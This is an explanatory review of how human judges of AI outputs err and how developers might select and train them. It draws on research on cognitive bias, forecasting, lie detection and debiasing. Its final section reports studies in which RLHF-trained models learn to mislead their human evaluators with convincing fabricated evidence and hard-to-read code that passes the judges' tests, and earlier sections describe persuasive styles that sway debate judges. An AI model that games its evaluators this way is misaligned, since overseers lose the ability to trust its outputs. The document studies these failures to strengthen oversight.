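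Stanovich and West's explanation depends partly on how psychologists measure a bias. To test for outcome bias, a researcher might describe a surgeon's decision to operate and ask participants how good it was, telling half of them that the patient lived and the other half that the patient died. Each participant sees only one version, so nothing alerts them that the outcome is influencing their rating. Someone who saw both versions would probably realize what was being tested, and a clever person might realize it sooner.

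A judge who rates a single AI answer is in the same position as those participants, because she never finds out how she would have rated the same answer at half the length or without the technical vocabulary.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Mandel and colleagues also showed each participant only one version and still found that anchoring and outcome bias fell with ability. The results may also differ because Stanovich and West tested university students, who vary less in ability than adults in general, and a narrow range of ability makes any correlation harder to detect. Mandel and colleagues count outcome bias as a successful replication, but the abstract of the 2008 paper lists it among the biases unrelated to ability. The two studies agree on belief bias and the conjunction fallacy but disagree on anchoring and outcome bias.

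Even where ability helps, the effect is modest. In their 2014 article, Stanovich and West put the correlations with ability at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks such as testing hypotheses, judging whether two things vary together and updating beliefs on new evidence. If ability and resistance to bias both follow bell curves, a person in the top half for ability would have a 56% to 61% chance of being in the top half for resisting the bias, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

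Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that measures of the two correlate positively and ask whether they are distinct at all. But rationality tests are often puzzles, which able people are good at. Checking a page of fluent AI prose doesn't feel like solving a puzzle, so the correlation might be weaker there. Giving IQ-style tests to people who rate AI outputs, and comparing their scores with the biases in their ratings, would settle this better than either side's argument.

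### Able people's opinions of themselves

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, had students read descriptions of common biases and rate how prone they and other people were to each. Students who did better on measures of ability and reflection had slightly larger blind spots. The size of a student's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased that student turned out to be, so these larger blind spots did not simply reflect accurate self-assessment.

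The main measure of ability in that study was students' own reports of their college admission scores, which they might have misremembered or inflated. Mandel and colleagues tested ability directly in two experiments and found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot in both. Ability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people in the blind spot.

The cause is also unclear. In the first experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings were about the same as everyone else's, but they rated other people as more biased. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot is partly an artefact of the questionnaire. Participants read that people in general show a bias and are then asked about the average person, so the polite answer is to agree. Nothing in the description implies that the participant is biased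 too.

Press accounts sometimes overstate this research. One magazine article presented the 2012 study as evidence that smart people are more biased. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects that claim. West and colleagues had written that most biases are less common among more able people, and that the blind spot is an exception.

The practical lesson for a developer choosing judges is to avoid asking candidates how biased they are. The most able judges may also be a little more likely to skip a precaution because they think it is meant for someone else, although neither study tested this.

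### When the judge prefers one answer

The idea that ability can make a bias worse comes mainly from work on politics. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an experiment. In one version the experiment tested a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
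| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to improve than those who didn't (75% versus 84%), but at a glance it seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number in the table. More than half of the participants got this wrong. As one would expect, people who scored higher on a numeracy test did better.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and their answers now depended partly on their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the division only when the obvious reading of the table doesn't suit them.

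This result would make ability tests a poor way to find unbiased judges, but most later studies have not supported it. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, though Kahan and Peters then replicated it successfully. Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues gave 1,015 adults in Sweden similar tables about refugees and crime. People's views on the subject clearly affected their answers, but more numerate people were less prone to this. A larger American study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a probability sample.

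Judging from these studies, numerate people are probably about as partisan as everyone else. Similarly, Stanovich and West describe myside bias as virtually independent of intelligence. So when an AI's answer touches on something the judge cares about, being good at reasoning tests does little to reduce the judge's bias, though it probably doesn't increase it.

### What legal training protects against

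Professional training may reduce bias more than general ability does, at least on politically charged questions. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave problems of legal interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether leaving water containers in the desert counted as littering under a statute. Some participants read that the water was for people crossing the border illegally, and others read that it was for workers building a border fence.

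The public's answers depended on whether they sympathised with the people in the story, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Yet the judges were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. They kept their strong political views out of a legal question, but their training didn't make them less partisan on other issues.

The law students are the most informative group. They had presumably done well on admission tests, so their reasoning ability should have been well above average, but they lacked years of practice and were only modestly less biased than the public. The comparison is imperfect because the groups also differed in age and other ways, but it suggests that practice protected against bias more than ability did.

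Judges did much worse in other experiments. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges. One group estimated the damages due to a badly injured man at about $1.25 million on average. A second group made the same estimate after reading that the defendant wanted the case dismissed because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The injuries were so serious that this claim was plainly wrong, but the second group's average was about $880,000.

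The judges also showed hindsight bias and overrated themselves relative to their colleagues. They did somewhat better than other groups on framing and on one type of statistical reasoning. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the same researchers gave the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones to trial judges in Florida, who on average answered only about 1.2 of the three correctly.

Training seems to protect people from bias where it gives them a well-practised method, rather than throughout their field. Lawyers spend years learning to read a statute without regard to who benefits. Setting damages is also ordinary work for a judge, but there is no comparable method for turning an injury into a sum of money, so an irrelevant number can influence the award. If the same holds for AI oversight, an experienced doctor might be hard to mislead about whether two drugs are safe together, because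 there are established steps for checking, but much easier to mislead about how good an answer is on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Persuasive styles in AI debates

None of these experiments involved judging AI. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test that did. Two language models argued about each of four short detective stories, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each model had three turns, first to describe the scene, then to make its case and finally to rebut its opponent. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

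The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal in a style meant to exploit a particular bias, and left the other side's words alone. There were four such styles:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to facts that the side stated at the beginning
- verbosity, which uses more words and adds a further supporting reason
- jargon, which dresses up the argument in legal or forensic language
- fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation

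Each story had one plain debate and two versions of each style for each side, for a total of 68 debates. The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific and kept 369 after checking that they had read properly. Each person read one debate, without the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. A correct choice earned them an extra 50 cents.

When the side that spoke first used one of the styles, 67% of judges chose it, compared with 50% when its opponent used one. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards whichever side used the style (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The true and false sides used the styles equally often, so the shift was unrelated to which side was right.

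The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people saw each style. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these styles work overall, but doesn't show which ones do.

In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first, slightly more than when that side used a persuasive style. Compared with the plain debates, the styles seem to have helped only the second speaker. Only 72 people read a plain debate, so this could easily be chance, but it makes the 8.6 points look less certain than the interval suggests.

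Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for persuasiveness. They tried each rewritten version on six language models and kept it only if it won over at least one and put none off. The result therefore shows what these styles can do when only successful examples are kept. That may still be the relevant case, because training an AI to win debates would presumably select for whatever works on the judge.

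Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, so this compares two stories with two others. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Four stories are too few to tell whether speaking first helps or whether the mysteries in which the culprit's accuser spoke first were easier.

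Overall, the judges were correct about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 107 most confident judges were correct less than half the time.

#### Did anyone notice?

After giving their verdict, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a debate with a persuasive style in it, 55% reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. That difference corresponds to a signal-detection d′ of less than 0.2, far below even that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

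Only 30% of the judges correctly named the side that had used the style, and 11% named the style itself. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias led these judges to discount the argument. The reverse is also possible, because the question came after the verdict and someone who has just rejected a side may be readier to call it biased. The judges who identified the side were no better at finding the culprit than the others (52% against 51%).

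This is what one would expect if judges don't notice the bias. A judge who doesn't realise that length or jargon is influencing her has no reason to use her reasoning ability to correct for it.

Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence found the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of the difference came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks in the carpet were the real clue and a colonel's large pockets were a distraction. In another story, these judges did slightly worse than the others. They also sided with the persuasive style about as often as the others did, so relying on physical evidence may improve accuracy without removing the bias.

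#### Experience did not help

Liu and colleagues also asked people about their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the particular bias in their debate. In an exploratory analysis, none of these four measures was associated with higher accuracy, and none consistently protected people against the persuasive styles.

People who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with little familiarity. With this many comparisons, one result like that can arise by chance. Familiarity with the bias made no difference to whether people followed the style, so knowing about it apparently doesn't help much if people don't notice it happening. The estimate is fairly precise (an odds ratio of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14).

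The study is fairly good evidence against choosing judges by asking about their experience, but it doesn't show that expert judges are no better than novices, and it provides little evidence about choosing judges by testing their ability. All four measures were self-reported rather than tests of reasoning, and the research on the blind spot is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own resistance to bias. The participants came from an online panel with a median age of 30, and someone there who claims a lot of experience with debates may have very little compared with a professional adjudicator.

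### Judges who defend a choice they did not make

People can fail to notice that a choice they made has been switched, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a classic experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly handed them the photo of the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

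In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with the kind of rating developers use in RLHF. Fifty people on Prolific read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Four times, each person saw the response they had rejected on the next page, presented as their choice, with a question asking why they had picked it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

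One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected to one. They might have thought the website was faulty, or not cared enough to complain. Wu points out that a developer who sees only the recorded ratings can't tell participants who stayed silent from those who noticed nothing.

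The experiment casts more doubt on the common safeguard of asking judges for their reasons than on the ratings themselves. Judges' explanations for undetected swaps were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write, so they would have told a reader very little about which judges had thought carefully. Nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary annotation, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, or even that the original choices were poor.

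Wu did not test whether more able people notice more swaps. They might, since remembering what you read a minute ago takes some of the same capacity as reasoning. But ability would help only people who were looking for swaps, and many seem not to have been.

### Where selecting for ability should help

Choosing more able judges should help most when an error breaks a rule the judge knows and the output gives her some reason to check. Examples include ignoring how rare a disease is and mistaking a correlation for a cause. The pharmacist who approved the answer about two drugs made this kind of error, and a colleague with a higher reasoning score would have been somewhat more likely to ask which patients had received both drugs.

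Belief bias is probably the best candidate. It fell with ability in both studies here that tested it, and it closely resembles what the experts in FindTheFlaws found hardest, which was spotting the flaw in an argument that reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. None of these studies checked whether experts with higher reasoning scores find more of these flaws, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

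There is much less reason to expect able judges to resist length, jargon, a confident tone or their own political preferences. Developers would do better to address these biases directly, for example by varying the order in which different judges see the two sides, or by choosing judges who disagree about politics. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, needs separate treatment, because in that case the judge's first impression comes from the AI.

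Correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 are weak enough that hiring from the top half of the ability range would still bring in many people who are more prone to a given bias than the average applicant. If a developer can measure the bias directly, using outputs whose faults are already known, that should be a better way to choose judges than an intelligence test.

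## Selecting and training better judges

A developer can choose judges by testing candidates on AI outputs whose faults it already knows and hiring everyone who scores above a cut-off. When it then tests the people it hired on new outputs, they will nearly always score lower, even if they are just as careful. A high score reflects both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over to the second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

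### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose candidates judge 70% of outputs correctly on average. True accuracy, the share a candidate would get right on an endless test, has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across candidates, so about two-thirds of them fall between 65% and 75%. One candidate gets 34 of the test's 40 items right, or 85%.

With only 40 items, luck spreads people's scores by √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40), which is about 7.2 points. That is more than the 5 points of real difference between them. The share of her lead that reflects skill is the variance of true accuracy divided by the total variance:

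5² ÷ (5² + 7.2²) ≈ 0.32.

A candidate who scored 85%, 15 points above the average, has an expected true accuracy of 70 + 0.32 × 15, or about 75%. A developer that hired everyone who scored at least 85% would take about one candidate in twenty, and as a group they would be right about 76% of the time. That is a useful gain over 70%, but a developer that took the test scores at face value would badly overestimate its judges' accuracy.

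A longer test leaves less room for luck:

| Items in the test | Share of the lead that reflects skill | Expected true accuracy of someone who scores 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 75% |
| 100 | 54% | 78% |
| 200 | 70% | 81% |
| 400 | 83% | 82% |

Far fewer people, well under one in a hundred, would reach 85% on the 400-item test. At five minutes per item, the test would also take each candidate about 33 hours, and someone would have to establish the right answer to every item beforehand.

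Making a test longer doesn't help if it measures the wrong skill. A candidate may do well on outputs that somebody has checked because she knows the answer or can run the code, but she has to weigh arguments to judge outputs that nobody can check. If the two skills correlate at 0.5, and people's accuracy has the same average and spread on both kinds of output, the candidate who scored 85% on 40 items would be right about 72% of the time on the outputs that nobody can check.

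In a 2018 talk, Askell listed what a test of judges needs, including a verifiable answer and a plausible false one. Without a plausible false answer, everyone looks like a good judge. She also noted that the requirements conflict, since a very plausible falsehood can make the question too hard for anyone.

Forecasting provides some evidence on how far skill carries over to questions that can't be checked yet. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions from 1987 to 2003, and could score the short-range ones years before the long-range ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists his correlations between short-range and long-range performance as 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. The experts' short-range record therefore predicted their long-range accuracy, but only moderately. Even long-range predictions can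 eventually be checked, whereas a judgement about whether an AI's safety argument is sound may never be.

### How superforecasters were found

Tetlock later led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when volunteers estimated the probabilities of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The volunteers had to have a degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, so they were probably more able than average to begin with.

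The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over the possible outcomes. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 either way.

At the end of the first year the project picked the 60 best scorers, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. These were the average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

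| Group | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In their first week on a question, superforecasters were about as accurate as people working alone were in the last week.

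Mellers and colleagues found no sign of regression to the mean in the 60 superforecasters' second year. This is surprising, because some of them must have been lucky in the first year. The most likely explanation is that working in elite teams improved their accuracy by about as much as regression reduced it. None of the project's top scorers worked alone, so it can't separate the two effects. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

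Individual forecasters' records do show regression to the mean. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that all forecasters' scores in successive years correlated at 0.65. Atanasov and Himmelstein give lower correlations, 0.37 and 0.44, for leaderboard positions in successive seasons. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who finished two standard deviations above the average would be expected to finish 0.8 above it next time, which is still good but much less exceptional.

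### Training and teams

The project randomly assigned the other volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates when they had them, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. In the middle weeks of first-year questions, untrained people scored 0.40 alone and 0.33 in teams, while trained people scored 0.36 alone and 0.30 in teams.

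These are large gains from 45 minutes of training, and they seem to have lasted. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a version of the training that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Teams also had an advantage in all four years, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

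Researchers now dispute whether people's judgement improved. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, and most events get easier to predict as they approach, so someone who waits can score better without judging better. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two years and controlled for such differences. The effects of training and teams mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) penalised late errors more heavily because late forecasts are easier, and also concluded that the training and teams may not have helped.

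The original researchers had partly anticipated this. They compared people only with others who answered the same question, and the effects remained when they adjusted for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of revisions. But if training teaches people to revise their forecasts more often, and revising makes them more accurate, adjusting for revisions would hide a real benefit. *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* proposes that Mellers and researchers who disagree with her run a joint study to settle the matter.

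The case for selecting good judges has held up better than the case for training them, since superforecasters look even better on Schuler and colleagues' preferred score than on older ones. But Hauenstein and colleagues found that strategic answering helped distinguish superforecasters from others, so some of their lead may come from good tournament tactics. Developers testing people who judge AI outputs can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same outputs and deadline.

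### What predicts a good forecaster

Recruiting people based on two years of their forecasts is slow, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to identify accurate forecasters. The correlations below come from the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, with signs changed so that a positive number means people with more of the quality were more accurate.

| What is known about the person | Correlation with accuracy |
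|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Closeness to the group's average forecast on other questions | 0.43 to 0.44 |
| How often they revise a forecast | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Scores on reasoning and numeracy tests | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Scores on political knowledge tests | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Academic citations (the h-index) | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Confidence | −0.20 |

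The studies differ in design, so small differences between rows mean little. But the information on a CV is close to useless for selecting judges, and a track record is the best guide. Most of the volunteers were well educated, which would weaken the correlation with education, though perhaps not by enough to change this conclusion.

Effort seems to matter as well as ability. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice and constant attention to the news. Tetlock has written that commitment to self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that figure, or a definition of what Tetlock had measured, and found neither.

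Closeness to the group's average forecast can be calculated without an answer key. Irving and Askell hoped for a way of picking judges that works without one in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The correlation of about 0.44 comes from 175 people who forecast 11 events, and it suggests that people near the consensus tend to be better forecasters, at least when the consensus is sensible. When most people make the same mistake, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, this method would select the people who make it most consistently.

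Short tests also look promising, though they miss many good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, but a cut-off at its 75th percentile would have rejected a third of known superforecasters. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, study another way to find good forecasters before the outcomes of their forecasts are known.

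### Whether skill carries over to other subjects

Superforecasters stayed accurate on topics ranging from elections to epidemics, but their task was always to estimate the probability of an event with a deadline. They could use the same method each time, starting with how often such events happen.

Tetlock's earlier data are a better test of transfer, because his experts made predictions both inside and outside their specialities. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations between the two of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Chance errors in both measurements lower these correlations, so the underlying skills are probably more closely related. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea of a superjudge who is excellent at everything. A developer who tests candidates on medical answers shouldn't assume that the winners will also be the best judges of legal ones,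 and could easily check by including both kinds of answer in the test.

### Why nobody has found reliable lie detectors

Selecting better judges works only if some people judge better than others. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo combined 247 samples of people who judged, without special equipment, whether strangers were lying. After removing the variation due to luck, they found that the standard deviation in the share of lies people caught was less than 1 percentage point. People differed much more in how trusting they were.

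Bond and DePaulo's earlier review had put average accuracy at 54%. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of a full percentage point, then someone who gets 28 out of 40 right, or 70%, has an expected true accuracy of 54.3%, by the same arithmetic as before. The test would need about 2,500 items for even half of a high scorer's lead over the average to reflect skill.

O'Sullivan and Ekman reported in 2004 that they had found 29 "wizards" of lie detection after testing thousands of people. Bond and Uysal (2007) replied in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* that chance could explain the results, because if enough people take a test, some will do extremely well by guessing.

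Professional experience doesn't seem to help much either. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled studies in which police officers, judges, psychologists and other professionals were about 56% accurate at telling lies from truth, compared with 54% for students and other members of the public. Neither experience nor confidence was closely related to accuracy.

Judging AI outputs probably resembles forecasting in some cases and lie detection in others. Judges can be skilled at checking a calculation or looking up a source, but there may be very little skill in deciding which of two fluent advocates to believe when the facts can't be checked. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, judges did about as badly as people do at lie detection, so choosing the top scorers from such a group might achieve nothing.

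### When practice makes people better

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that practice builds reliable intuition only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is true or what will happen next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The two had spent years on opposite sides of the argument about expert intuition. Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions at a glance, while Kahneman had studied experts whose confidence was unjustified.

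Lie detection meets neither condition. Liars show few reliable signs of lying, and a police officer who believes a false story often never finds out it was false.

Rating AI outputs often fails the second condition, because raters don't find out whether they were right. A programmer who approves some code and then runs it learns within seconds whether it works. But a doctor who rates a chatbot's advice never meets the patient, and could approve the same dangerous mistake for a year without discovering it. Telling raters how often they agree with one another doesn't solve this, because it teaches them to match other raters rather than to be accurate.

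Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

The first condition can also fail, because the cues can change when developers release a new model. This happened to one of Russell and colleagues' expert annotators. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be expert in one part of their job and poor in another. For example, an auditor who is good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

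### Training people to recognise AI text

Early attempts at training were brief and had little effect. In *All That's "Human" Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained people whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written a story, news article or recipe. The participants did no better than chance. The researchers then tried training people with detailed instructions, examples with comments, or pairs of human and AI texts to compare. The best method raised accuracy to 55%, but the improvement across the three kinds of text was not statistically significant.

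Training with feedback has worked better. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (Milička, Marklová et al., 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants had to say which was which, and a random half learned the right answer after each pair. That half became more accurate and better at knowing when they were likely to be wrong. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

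Kahneman and Klein would predict this, and it fits the much larger advantage of people who use language models every day. The two training studies differ too much to compare directly, but because Milička and colleagues assigned participants at random, their study shows that feedback itself helped. Neither study tested whether training helps people notice false AI answers, which may have no consistent style to learn.

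### Training against bias

A single training session can reduce some biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested a training video and a computer game that gave people practice and feedback on their own biases. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

The tests in such experiments often look much like the training, so people may only have learned to recognise a type of question. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to rule this out. Without mentioning bias, they gave business students and other postgraduates a coursework case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those who had already played a debiasing game were less likely than those who would play it later to choose the solution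 that confirmed their first hypothesis.

That is encouraging, but there is little similar evidence. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviewed the literature and found only about a dozen sound studies of whether debiasing training lasts or carries over to different tasks, and almost all of them were about whether it lasts. The review concluded that the evidence was too thin to show that such training improves decisions in real life.

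Teaching people who judge AI outputs the names of biases is unlikely to be enough, since familiarity with a bias didn't protect Liu and colleagues' judges. A more promising approach is to have judges rate a plain and a jargon-filled version of the same answer some weeks apart, then show them the difference between their scores. This gives them feedback on a mistake they couldn't have noticed from a single rating.

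### How AI developers screen their raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI screened the contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a rough guide. It also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts and asked which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify.

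This screening selects people who think like the researchers, whether or not the researchers are right. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether they would prefer the same outputs as the screened group. The screened contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and the unscreened ones 77%, so these figures show no clear benefit from the screening.

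OpenAI relied more on credentials when it chose the professionals who graded GDPval. If grading resembles forecasting, a record of their past judgements would have predicted their accuracy better than their years of experience did.

A developer could build such a record without a long entrance exam by mixing outputs with known faults into the ordinary work and telling judges afterwards how they did. It could then retain those who keep doing well. A judge who saw ten of these outputs a week would complete the equivalent of a 200-item test in 20 weeks, and would get the prompt feedback that most raters lack. The developer would need a steady supply of fresh examples, because judges share tips and new models make new kinds of mistakes. This method would also measure only how well judges catch the kinds of fault that somebody already knew how to find.

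## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's mistakes

A test of judges measures their accuracy on the outputs in the test, and training changes a model's outputs. If a developer rewards the model for each answer a judge accepts, it will produce more answers like the accepted ones, including the kinds of wrong answers the judge missed. A judge who makes few mistakes at the start of training may therefore make many by the end, even if she is just as careful.

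Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Two judges each accept 90% of its right answers. A layperson also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, while an expert accepts only 5%. Now suppose that training leaves the model right 60% of the time but turns all its wrong answers into a kind that the expert always accepts. For every 100 answers, the results are:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
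|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson, before training | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Expert, before training | 54 | 2 | 4% |
| Expert, after training | 54 | 40 | 43% |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls the figure in the last column "false trust". A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't calculate it and sees only that the expert's approval rate has risen from 56% to 94%, which looks like a great success.

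Even if training turned only one wrong answer in six into the kind that the expert always accepts, about 13% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, the same share as for the layperson before training.

Expertise makes it harder for a model to find wrong answers that a judge will accept. Suppose the model can't answer a question correctly, and an expert has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong attempt. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that she has accepted at least one. For a layperson who accepts 20% of wrong answers, the chance is about the same after five attempts. The expert therefore slows the search by a factor of about four, but a long training run includes so many attempts that the model can still find a wrong answer she accepts, unless there are none.

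This example is pessimistic, because training on a good judge's verdicts should also make correct answers more common. The model may mostly learn to answer correctly if that is the easiest way to get the judge's approval.

### Models trained on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

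The 35 judges of the story questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 judges of the programs were engineering and computer science students who knew Python.

The researchers used automatic stand-ins for human approval during training. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

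| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people accepted many more of their mistakes. In the first row, judges did worse than random guessing.

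The trained models invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so judges had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 27% of the full test suite. The original model's program passed 58%, but its error was easy to find.

Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. But Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less able judges. The story judges were also close to guessing even before the training, because nobody can properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) in three minutes.

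#### A problem with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the story questions correctly. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the argument but none of the story, so it couldn't check the argument. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

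Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model stayed close to chance, though its accuracy did not fall.

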